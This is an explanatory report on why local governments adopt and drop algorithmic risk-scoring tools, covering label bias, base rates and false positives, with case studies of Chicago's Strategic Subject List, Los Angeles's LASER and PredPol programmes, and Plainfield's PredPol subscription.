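# Why local governments adopt and then abandon algorithmic decision tools

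## How a risk score enters a public decision

Since about 2010, cities and counties have bought or built computer systems that help officials decide whom to investigate, where to send a patrol or which water pipe to dig up. Most of these systems produce a risk score, a number computed from recorded data that ranks people, places or applications by how likely some outcome is. Many of these governments have since dropped the systems. This report covers why they did so and what they would have needed to use such systems safely. Chappidi and Singh (2026) argue in *To Build or Not to Build?* that a decision to drop a system reveals which considerations actually matter when an organisation chooses its tools.

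### From records to a decision

A hypothetical county pays a benefit to 10,000 people and suspects that some of the payments are based on errors. The county is the deployer, meaning the public body that uses a system, whoever built it. Its welfare department wants to know who is receiving money without being entitled to it, but has no record of this. It does have records of several years of investigations, some of which found errors. It therefore uses "investigated and found in error" as the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

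Analysts then fit the model, using software to find which facts in the old files, such as the length of a claim or a recent change of address, tended to go with the label, and how much weight each should get. The finished model gives every current file a score. The choice of method can make little difference. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Among the 4,244 people with the highest scores, the machine-learning model identified only about 10 percent more of the eventual victims than linear regression.

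The source of the data matters much more. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that many local governments lack the records or staff to fit their own model, so they take a free tool or buy or license one from a vendor. That tool may have been built on data from a quite different population. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which its developers built on a sample of 452 Ohio defendants and which jurisdictions across the United States later used.

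To act on a risk score, an agency needs a threshold, the value above which the system flags a case. Liu and colleagues write that an agency can set it by weighing the harm of a wrong flag against the harm of a missed case, or by how many cases its budget allows it to handle. If the invented county has enough investigators for 1,000 files a year, the threshold falls at the thousandth-highest score, and the person with that score is flagged partly because of how many investigators the county has. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which method an agency used. Many American judges see a score called the Public Safety Assessment before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. It comes with a widely circulated table linking scores to recommendations, and Liu and colleagues found it unclear how the cut-offs were chosen.

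Next, an official sees the flag and decides whether to act on it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a 30-month trial that randomly determined whether the judge in each case saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment. Seeing it made little difference to judges' decisions overall, so defendants' later behavior differed little too. In Kentucky, judges released more people without money bail after a 2011 law required them to consider a similar score. But the short-term increase was larger for white defendants than for Black defendants, by 30 percent among those with low scores and 62 percent among those with moderate scores. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed either result, because both depended on how judges used the score.

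The last step is an action that affects a person, such as a letter, a home visit, a stopped payment or an offer of help. Even a correct prediction can lead to a poor choice of action. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that scored unemployed people by how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend job services. The predicted length of unemployment turned out to have no general relation to how much the services helped. The programme had ranked people roughly by need. Ranking them by how much the services would help them would have made better use of the money, but that is much harder to estimate.

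### What the label leaves out

The label is usually the weakest point in this process. Public records show whom officials investigated, arrested or took into care. They miss some people who did what the tool is meant to predict, and those people are not a random selection.

Crime is the best-documented case. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, report results from the US government's national survey of crime victims, which includes crimes the police never heard about. Victims or others reported about 48 percent of violent victimizations and 30 percent of property victimizations to the police. The share varied by offence, from 75 percent of motor vehicle thefts to about 25 percent of other thefts. A model trained on police reports therefore has data on most car thefts but lacks data on most other thefts, such as those of bicycles. Arrest records are even less complete,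 since police make no arrest for many of the crimes they know about. For minor offences such as drug possession, an arrest also depends heavily on where officers were looking.

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome used to build a risk score differs systematically from the outcome that matters. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) works through the standard example, in which rearrest stands in for reoffending. More data of the same kind does not help, because the model only learns the pattern of arrests more precisely. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) varied their assumptions about how far arrests misstate offending in two real criminal justice data sets. They found that even small biases could cast doubt on a conclusion about whether a tool treats racial groups alike.

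Another defect of the county's benefit files is that they contain a finding only if an investigator chose to check them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem formally. Let *X* stand for the recorded facts about a person, *Y* = 1 for the outcome and *D* = 1 for an official's decision to act. The agency wants to estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the facts, but its files only let it estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the same chance among people an official had already chosen to act on. Child protection agencies have the same problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that they observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they decided to investigate. Counting every unchecked file as free of error would be worse, because any group that investigators used to check more often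 would then look riskier merely for having been checked.

The same gap makes tests of the finished model unreliable. If the test cases come from the same files, a good result means that the model agrees with past practice, which may have been poor. The most direct remedy is to investigate some files chosen at random. This takes staff time and puts blameless people through an inquiry, so agencies have reason to avoid it.

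Sometimes a better label exists. Heller and colleagues chose to predict who would be shot instead of who would be arrested for a shooting. They rejected arrests because true offending goes unobserved and nobody could have checked how biased the predictions were. Police record shooting victims far more consistently. This choice changed the purpose of the predictions from finding likely offenders to finding people in danger.

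### Why most flags are wrong

Assume the best case, in which the county has solved all these problems and its label is perfect. The numbers below are invented. Of the 10,000 people scored, 300 have a real error in their claim, so the base rate, the share of the scored population with the predicted outcome, is 3 percent. The county flags the 1,000 people with the highest scores.

| | Error in the claim | No error | Total |
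|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The model flags two thirds of the people with errors and does not flag about 92 percent of those without. It classifies 9,100 of 10,000 people correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 91 percent accuracy, although a system that flagged nobody would be 97 percent accurate. Of the model's 1,000 flags, 800 are false positives, meaning that the predicted outcome is absent in those cases.

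The reason is the size of the two groups. There are about 32 people without an error for every person with one, so a small rate of mistakes among the many outweighs a high rate of success among the few. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the system flags and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

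With *s* at two thirds and *f* at 8.2 percent, as in the table, this comes to 20 percent. If the base rate were 30 percent and *s* and *f* stayed the same, 78 percent of flags would be correct. To get even half of its flags right at a base rate of 3 percent, the county would have to cut *f* to about 2 percent without missing any more true cases.

Lift, calculated from the same table, makes the model look better. It is the rate at which flagged cases prove correct divided by the rate for cases picked at random, which here is 20 percent divided by 3 percent, or about 6.7. Both descriptions are accurate, and an official needs to hear both.

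When a tool moves somewhere the outcome is rarer, a larger share of its flags are wrong. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that in some jurisdictions using the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool, so its thresholds led to too much detention. If the invented county had a base rate of 0.3 percent and the same *s* and *f*, about 98 percent of the flags would be wrong.

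Real figures can look much like the table. Of the 500 Chicagoans Heller and colleagues' model ranked as highest risk, almost 17 percent were victims of a shooting within 18 months and about 83 percent were not. The lift was 19 against other people with recent police contact and 106 against all residents of the city, so it helps to ask which group a vendor's multiple is measured against. "Wrong" has a looser sense here than in the benefit example, because a claim either contains an error or does not, whereas a person at very high risk of being shot can escape by luck.

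How much the 83 percent matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Heller and colleagues calculate that a service that halved the risk for those 500 people would pay for itself at up to $190,900 per person, even though most of them would never have been shot. If police used the same list to choose whom to stop, several hundred people would be subject to stops because of a prediction that never came true, and Heller and colleagues warn against that use.

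### Safe use, and the power to stop

A government can safely use a system when four conditions hold: the system does better than the existing process at its stated aim; the deployer knows the system's errors, and those errors are acceptably distributed; the people affected can contest the result; and someone can stop the system. A false positive rate is therefore not enough to decide whether a government should use it.

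The existing process is how officials made the decision before the system arrived. Liu and colleagues adopt the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an agency would do without a model, which is rarely careful expert judgement in every case. Scarce housing, for instance, may go to whoever applied first or had the more persuasive caseworker. Lift instead compares the model with random selection, which no investigator uses. If the county's investigators find 150 errors in every 1,000 files they choose themselves, a model that finds 200 adds 50. Compared with random selection, which would find 30, it seems to add 170. Often there is no figure for the existing process. Heller and colleagues could not tell whether their model would allocate violence-prevention services more fairly than current practice, because they had no systematic data on current practice.

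Whether the distribution of errors is acceptable is partly a moral question, and the competing statistical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The right to contest a decision is easier to define, but it costs more than agencies like to admit. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch national government's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, which wrongly flagged some 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and left them no recourse. Proper appeals need staff who can reopen a file and explain it, and paying for their time reduces the savings that justified the purchase.

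Wang and colleagues would go further than these four conditions. They hold that any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future, and bases decisions about the person on that prediction, is illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids a list of recurring flaws. The argument is strong where a flag leads to punishment, but weaker where the alternative is an official's hunch, which is also based on partial records and which nobody can test on 10,000 cases. Because the argument concerns predictions about people, it does not apply to predictions about pipes.

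Several bodies have some power over an algorithmic system in a city or county. The department that runs it can usually switch it off soonest, but has invested its own money and reputation in it. The elected council votes on the budget and can often forbid a use. An auditor can examine the system and publish the findings, but usually can't order a change. A court can strike the system down once somebody sues. Residents and journalists have no such authority, though they often start the process. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the state of Arkansas used an algorithm to cut the home-care hours of disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. No one in the state could explain the algorithm's results to one person who lost hours. That person wrote to officials asking them to turn it off. They resisted, and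 the state stopped using the algorithm only after three years of pressure and a state court's ruling against it.

Abandonment is a decision by the responsible body to stop building or using a system, for any reason. Chappidi and Singh use the word in this sense, which includes systems that ended for lack of money, staff or interest and leaves open whether the decision was a good one. Johnson and colleagues use it only for systems dropped because of harm. They worked from public documents and suspect that other motives, including financial ones, never appeared there, so the announced reason may not be the whole reason.

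The hypothetical county could be wrong to scrap its model or wrong to keep it. If it scraps the model because a newspaper reports that four in five flags are wrong, it goes back to investigators whose choices were wrong 85 times in 100, and it loses 50 correct findings a year. But if the 800 false positives fall mostly on one neighbourhood, or if no one in the department can tell people why they were flagged, the county would be right to scrap the model despite losing those 50 findings.

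## Chicago's list of people predicted to shoot or be shot

From 2012 to 2019 the Chicago Police Department used statistical models to estimate who was likely to shoot someone or be shot. The first five versions were called the Strategic Subject List, and the sixth was the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. Few American police forces have tried anything similar. John Hollywood, in *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2024), names only two other programmes, a Florida sheriff's office programme and a Los Angeles police list of "chronic offenders". Hollywood works at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and helped evaluate the Chicago programme.

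### Six models on federal money

Federal grants paid for the models. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) puts the total at $3.8 million. A research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built and ran all six versions. The department sent records without names to the team, the team sent back scores, and the department matched the scores to people.

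No one can know whether Chicago would have built such a list with its own money, but a grant makes the decision easier. A department that pays from its own budget has to give something else up, so it has a reason to ask how much a model would add to the existing process. With a grant, Chicago could try the idea before asking that question.

The first version of the model had only two inputs, both based on whom a person had been arrested with. Suppose police once arrested Ann and Bob together, and someone later killed Bob. Ann then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police separately arrested Carl with Ann, Carl has a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated the person's risk of being killed. Each extra link raised the estimate by more than the one before. For some people with many links, the estimated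 odds were thousands of times higher than for the general public. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, attribute such figures more to the shape of the fitted curve than to real danger. The developers capped this multiple at "500+".

Later versions predicted whether a person would become a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. In practice, people counted if they were victims or were arrested. Version 5 used a person's age at the latest arrest, the number of times they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, the trend in their involvement in crime, and whether police had recorded them as a gang member. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang membership, and sorted people into five tiers instead of giving them a score. According to the Chicago Police Department's public description,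 people in the top tier had a 27 to 35 percent chance of becoming a victim or being arrested, and people in the bottom tier had a chance of 1 percent or less.

In March 2013 district commanders received a list of 426 names. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The number grew because later versions covered everyone police had arrested at least once in the previous four years. The department put all the results on an internal dashboard, so the list in effect no longer had a threshold. Someone arrested once for a driving offence could have a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrest record could not, because the department gave identification numbers to arrestees but not to victims.

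### What officers did with a score

The 2013 list came with almost no instructions. Commanders were responsible for the listed people in their districts. Headquarters encouraged commanders to use the department's existing anti-gang programmes but let them decide what to do. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. In seven, officers sought out listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers were to approach listed people if they happened to notice them, and the other five districts mixed the two approaches. Only one district had a formal programme of letters and visits that involved a social-service organisation.

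The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered to their superiors for crime in their districts. More than two thirds did not mention the list. When senior officers did give guidance, one suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer. Hollywood told The Verge in *Chicago's predictive policing tool just failed a major test* (2016) that as many as 11 violence-reduction initiatives were under way and that the list "just got lost".

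In later years the scores were used officially both to offer help and to seek tougher prosecution. Under the Custom Notification Program, police and outreach workers visited people at high risk, warned them and offered them social services. The police department's orders said that a person who had received a notification could face harsher charges if arrested again. In a joint programme with county prosecutors, which sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, a commander could count the score as one of ten criteria. The score was also a component of the department's gang strategy.

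In its public description of the sixth model, the department said that the model helped to prioritise notifications and was never used in enforcement decisions. But in August 2019 the order governing the prosecution programme still referred to the Strategic Subject List. The reference does not prove that any particular arrest followed from a score, but a resident who read the public description would have had an incomplete idea of what the department's rules allowed.

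### What the pilot changed

RAND measured the programme's effects on listed people only for the 2013 pilot. Random assignment to the list would have allowed the cleanest test, but the department would not do it. Saunders and colleagues instead used the way the department had compiled the list. It was supposed to include the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone who scored 500 or more. But headquarters staff reviewed the names and left out some high scorers, and some districts with few high scorers listed people with lower scores. As a result, the list included many people and omitted many others with similar scores.

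The comparison group came from 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one link to a homicide victim. The researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, sex, race, arrest history, contact with police and score. This weighting reduced the group's effective sample size to about 273. The listed people still had a higher average score, 269 against 209, and the researchers also adjusted for this difference. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the evaluation's standard errors.

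| Outcome over one year | Likelihood relative to comparison group | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |

Being on the list had no detectable effect on whether a person was shot or killed. The estimates are imprecise, so the list could have had a substantial benefit or harm that the study didn't detect. There is little reason to suspect a large benefit, however, because most listed people received nothing beyond more attention from police. They were about 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have a contact card, the form on which officers record an encounter. Homicides across the city did fall after the list appeared, by about four a month beyond the long-term trend. But when the researchers gave their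 model false starting dates, as early as October 2012, they found similar falls, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after March 2013 were on the list. They made up 0.7 percent of the people listed, a homicide rate more than 200 times that of residents without a criminal record but only about twice that of the 17,754 people with links who were left off.

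The only clear difference was in arrests for shootings, which involved nine listed people and five in the matched comparison group. One possible explanation is that police attention provoked more violence, but Saunders and colleagues found no sign of this in their interviews, and the extra contact with police did not account for the extra arrests. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. A third possibility is that the listed people were more active offenders in ways the data did not capture, since headquarters staff had used their own intelligence to choose among high scorers.

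If the department's explanation is right, it also casts doubt on later claims about the list's accuracy. Police claimed that the list contained 80 percent of the people arrested in connection with shootings in 2016, according to a newspaper column from that year preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Nobody outside the department had verified the figure. If officers start investigations by checking the list, the people they arrest will tend to be on it, even if the list is poor at predicting who shoots. Those arrests then become labels for the next version of the model. Data on victims are better evidence of the list's accuracy, because police are no more likely to record that someone was shot if that person is on the list.

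The department replied in 2016 that RAND had tested Version 1, from August 2012, and that Version 5 was already in use and "significantly improved". There was no evaluation of Version 5 to support this claim. Saunders and colleagues had acknowledged that the model was changing, but they had evaluated what happened when officers received the predictions, not how accurate the predictions were. A better model would not have given commanders guidance on what to do about the people listed. Fortune (2016) reported that Hollywood blamed the implementation more than the idea of predictive policing.

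Later work in Chicago supports the view that prediction was not the main problem with the Strategic Subject List. Using the city's police records, Heller and colleagues built a model that identified people at very high risk of being shot. A separate risk assessment, described in the UChicago Crime Lab's *SPRA Research Brief* (2021), helps community organisations find people who may need services. The research team does not give the police the non-public data behind this assessment, so officers cannot use it as a list of suspects, whereas the Strategic Subject List had no such barrier.

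### What the Inspector General found

The Office of Inspector General, an independent city agency that reviews how other departments are run, examined Versions 5 and 6. It published its advisory on 23 January 2020, after the programme had ended.

Its first finding was that the scores and tiers were unreliable as a basis for police work. The department did not update any scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Each score was a prediction for the next 18 months, so every score on the dashboard had expired well before the department replaced it. People who had gone four years without an arrest kept their scores, and people arrested for the first time had none. The records also contained errors, such as crimes dated after the supposed offender's death, although these affected a small share of people.

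Officers had little help in interpreting the scores. The only training material for commanders dated from Version 3 and described an input that Version 5 no longer used. Two commanders did not know of any formal training. The score was supposed to express a probability, but one commander and an intelligence officer had come to treat it as a sign of gang membership. The commander estimated that 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and the intelligence officer said that all of them were. In the department's own data, 16.3 percent were confirmed gang members.

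Every sworn officer could look up scores, and no supervisor monitored how officers used them. The county sheriff received scores under a 2015 agreement, the mayor's office received emails that sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had one, and prosecutors received records containing defendants' scores or tiers. Senior staff nonetheless told the Inspector General's office that no outside agency had access. Staff at these three agencies said they had no guidelines for using the scores.

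The models also treated an arrest as proof of an offence, even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. The score could then lead to a notification, and to harsher charges after a later arrest. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that future models treat arrests with and without a conviction differently. That would protect people from being penalised for unproven offences, but it would not remove the bias in whom police arrest. Convictions can also take years, which makes them a poor guide to immediate danger. The office recognised the delay and did not ask the department to wait for verdicts.

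Neither the department nor RAND evaluated Versions 2 to 5, although a grant extension had set aside money to evaluate Version 5. The department also had no plan for keeping the models going without federal money or the university. In August 2019, the department still did not have the algorithm. On 21 November, three weeks after it stopped using the model, it told the Inspector General's office that it expected to receive the algorithm the following week.

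### Why the programme ended

The department launched the sixth model in January 2019, with its grant due to run out in September. In August it told the Inspector General's office that it would end the programme. The grant expired on 30 September, and the department stopped using the model on 1 November.

According to the Associated Press report *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* (2020), a police spokesman gave a different reason, saying that the department had decided to stop after RAND reviewed the programme in 2019. RAND did not publish *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* by Agniel, Woods and colleagues (2019) until 3 December, but the department could have learned of the findings earlier, so the date alone does not rule out this explanation. RAND also had serious objections. In Hollywood's account, the scores held too little information to guide any intervention,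 and they were updated months or years apart although a person's risk can change quickly. But he also recalls that the department stopped work on the model and asked RAND to evaluate its real-time crime centres instead, which suggests that it was already losing interest in the model.

The department kept the programme for more than three years after the 2016 evaluation and launched a new version in that time. Public criticism did not end the programme either. Journalists had been asking since at least 2014 whether the list amounted to racial profiling, and in 2017 the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a version of it after a long legal fight. The Inspector General's inquiry was under way by April 2019 and may have added some pressure, but the advisory was published too late to have any effect.

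The end of the grant best explains when the department ended the programme. It explains less fully why, because a department that valued the scores could have looked for other money and asked for the algorithm sooner. The poor evidence probably helps explain why the department did neither. Still, the programme had survived a discouraging evaluation and years of bad publicity while federal money lasted, and another grant might well have kept it going.

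Stopping the model did not remove the scores from other records. Since March 2015 officers had been writing them into arrest reports, which outside agencies could read. The Inspector General's office advised the department to delete scores from its databases, remove references to the models from its orders, tell its staff the programme was over and make sure outside agencies no longer had access, including through emails. It also advised the department to check whether officers' other methods of identifying people at risk had any empirical basis. Its recommendations for closing the programme did not include withdrawing notifications that a score had prompted or telling people that they had been scored.

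## Crime forecasting in Los Angeles and Plainfield

Chicago's models scored people, but dozens of American police departments have bought software that scores places. The best known is PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021. The Los Angeles Police Department began using it in 2011. Los Angeles also ran LASER, a programme that scored people and marked out places. The city dropped LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. Officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, hardly used PredPol, and the city gave up its subscription.

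### From crime reports to boxes on a map

PredPol uses the type, place and time of each crime in police records, and no information about individual people. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that Los Angeles tested. The software splits a police division into squares 150 metres (about 500 feet) on a side, estimates the expected crime rate in each, and marks the squares with the highest rates for the next shift.

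The method comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries and car thefts show a similar pattern. For any one box, the expected rate of crime at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω* exp(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

Here *μ* is the background rate, which reflects how much crime the box has had over the past 365 days. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the box, and *tᵢ* is the time of each one. In this version, each crime temporarily raises the expected rate, but only in its own box. The average number of further crimes that one crime sets off is *θ*, and *ω* determines how quickly the increase fades as the exponential term, exp, shrinks from 1 towards 0.

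Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, and that *θ* and *ω* are both 0.1. A burglary yesterday raises the expected rate by about 0.009, or nearly half, to 0.029 a day. Half of that increase is gone after about a week. Even at the higher rate, the chance of a crime in the box during a 12-hour shift is only about 1.5 percent.

Nobody can observe whether one burglary set off another, so the software estimates *μ*, *θ* and *ω* by alternating between two steps. Starting from a guess at the three values, it calculates the probability that each crime was set off by a particular earlier one or belonged to the background. It then recalculates the values from those probabilities, and repeats until they settle. In the Los Angeles trial, it did this every morning and put the 20 highest-risk boxes on a map, which commanders printed for their officers. The map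 always showed 20 boxes, even when the risk that day was low.

### The developers' trial

Los Angeles, unlike Chicago, tested its algorithm against the existing process in a randomised trial. The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, for a total of 510 days across the divisions. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose boxes for their maps, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The two maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds.

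In one division, Mohler and colleagues also tested each method on days when officers did not have its map, so that patrols could not affect the result. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.1 percent for the analyst's boxes and 1.0 percent for random ones. In a similar test in Kent, England, where the analyst relied more on knowledge of known offenders, the algorithm predicted 1.4 times as much crime as the analyst in one district and 1.7 times as much in another. The software also saved labour, since the Los Angeles analysts each spent one and a half to two hours a day on their boxes.

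In the trial's best-known result, patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 percent, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. Patrols guided by analysts had no statistically significant effect. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the trial "very rigorous" and the method "effective" in *Micro Places*, its listing of policing studies.

The evidence that the algorithm predicted crime accurately is stronger than the evidence that it reduced crime. The 7.4 percent fall comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, rather than comparing algorithm days with analyst days. Nobody had randomised that time. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and they had less of it on days with many crimes, so lower crime could partly explain the extra patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a later paper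 by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom helped develop the algorithm, put the fall under the analysts' maps at 3.5 percent. It acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had.

Five of the trial paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. These interests gave departments a reason to want an independent test, though they don't make the figures wrong. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe (2020) reported less property crime where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but the areas were so small that statistical significance was hard to reach.

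### LASER's points

LASER began in one part of Los Angeles in September 2011 and had spread to 16 of the police department's 21 geographic areas by 2018. Like Chicago's list, it was funded mainly by federal grants, which came to about $900,000. Half of the programme sent extra patrols to zones with a history of gun crime, and the other half listed "chronic offenders".

An analyst could work out a person's score by hand. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives the original rules:

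| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 |
| Any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 |
| Any violent crime on record | 5 |
| Each "quality police contact" in the past two years | 1 |

In 2017 the department changed the third and fourth rules, giving five points for each incident involving a gun and five for each arrest for violent crime in the past two years. Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. Officers received bulletins with those people's photographs, addresses and vehicles, and could visit them, check whether they were complying with parole, or send them a letter saying the police were watching.

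The Inspector General's office, which works for the civilian commission that oversees the department, found that many areas did not follow these rules. When the department suspended the database in August 2018, the database listed 637 people, of whom 233 were active. Of the 637, 112 people, 37 of them active, had no points, apparently because officers had simply suggested their names. Only 255 people had a breakdown of their points. Of those, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest. Of eight areas that the office visited, two did not use points and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.

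Follow-up with listed people varied just as much. Four of the eight areas sent letters, and two did no follow-up of any kind. When officers across the city looked for someone on the list, they usually failed to find the person. The active list was 53 percent Latino and 31 percent Black, which was close to the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime. This suggests that the list was no more skewed than the department's arrests, but it does not show whether those arrests were fair.

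The evidence that LASER reduced crime came from the organisation that had helped design it and received $413,000 of the grant money. The organisation reported that homicides in the first area fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The Inspector General's office knew of no later study. Its own comparison of 2017 with 2018 showed that violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the LASER zones and 4 percent outside them. The amount of patrolling was also uncertain because three areas had drawn a zone around a police building, and cars parked there accounted for up to a third of all the patrol time the department had recorded.

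### What the department could not measure

PredPol had a similar problem, because the two computer systems that recorded how long officers spent in its boxes gave conflicting figures. For one area in 2018, the first system gave 3,877 hours and the second 901. For another, they gave 9 and 373. The Inspector General's office could not reconcile the figures and abandoned its attempt to compare patrol time with crime in each area. After eight years, the department could not tell whether PredPol was reducing car crime.

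Officers also seem to have made little use of the boxes. In January 2019 the vehicle-tracking system logged 24,247 visits, but about 74 percent lasted less than a minute, and many were probably cars driving past. The visits totaled about 1,293 hours. If Los Angeles was receiving roughly a thousand boxes a day, the average given in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, each box got two or three minutes of police time a day. In the trial, each of the algorithm's boxes had received about 31 minutes. Even if the trial's result was right, it was based on much more patrol time per box than the city was providing by 2019.

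The police chief, Michel Moore, defended both programmes before the commission on 9 April 2019. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), Moore argued that they had helped produce the lowest crime rates in years and that the algorithms did not use race or gender. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reports that a commissioner asked why the department would not pause the location-based tools until someone had evaluated them. Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage.

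The argument from falling crime is weak, because crime changes for many reasons and the department's records were not enough to isolate the effect of either programme. Leaving out race also does not settle whether the forecasts were fair, since address is closely tied to race in a segregated city. Moore's worry about disadvantage was more reasonable, because officers would still have had to patrol somewhere, and in the trial the analysts' choices had been less accurate than the algorithm's.

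The programmes ended in stages:

- In August 2018 the department stopped issuing its lists of chronic offenders, after public protest. It did not tell the public until March 2019.
- On 10 April 2019, the day after the commission meeting, it ended the rest of LASER. A spokesman said that the data was "inconsistent" and that the department wanted to reassess it.
- On 15 April 2020 it ended PredPol. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo in which Moore gave the reason as a freeze on new contracts during the Covid-19 pandemic.

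The stated reason for ending LASER matches what the Inspector General's office had found a month earlier. The reason for ending PredPol is harder to assess. The department was getting the software free in 2019, but it apparently faced a new bill by April 2020, when Moore was citing projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group that had campaigned against both programmes, said its organising had forced the decision. Both explanations can be partly true, because a department short of money will first consider cutting programmes it can't show to be useful, and the campaign had helped bring about the review that exposed the lack of evidence.

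### Plainfield's empty boxes

Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol and $15,500 for a second, less than the cost of employing one officer. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, found the company's predictions for dozens of police departments on an unprotected server. It asked 38 departments for records of when officers had visited the predicted places. Only Plainfield supplied enough for a test.

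Those records showed police visits to 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The Markup excluded those boxes, since a patrol might have prevented the crime, and checked the remaining 23,631 predictions against crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type, in the right place, during the right shift. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a hit rate of under half a percent. The Markup used squares 600 feet wide to allow for errors in the addresses, which made a match more likely.

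This low figure means little without knowing how other ways of choosing boxes would have scored. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so one 600-foot square is about one 465th of the city. The city had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in the 297 days of the test, or 0.22 per shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. A box placed at random would have matched one of them about 0.05 percent of the time (0.22 divided by 465). The same calculation for burglary gives 0.04 percent.

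| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Software's hit rate | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Hit rate of random boxes | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Lift | about 12 | 2 to 3 |

The Markup wrote that the software did only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That is roughly fair for burglary but not for robbery and assault, where the software did about 12 times better than random guessing, although this figure is based on only 20 correctly predicted crimes. The software made more than 5,700 predictions of robbery or assault, but there were so few of these crimes that even a perfect forecaster who put one box on every crime, in every shift that covered it, would have had a hit rate below 5 percent. In the part of the Los Angeles trial that tested accuracy without patrols, only about 1 percent of the algorithm's boxes contained a crime, yet the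 algorithm predicted more than twice as many crimes as the analyst.

Police officers do not patrol at random, however. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. Choosing boxes at random from those blocks would give a lift of about 11. If crime in Plainfield is equally concentrated, an officer who knew the worst blocks could have matched the software on robbery and beaten it on burglary. Nobody measured which boxes Plainfield's officers would have chosen, so the test cannot show whether the forecasts would have improved on the existing process.

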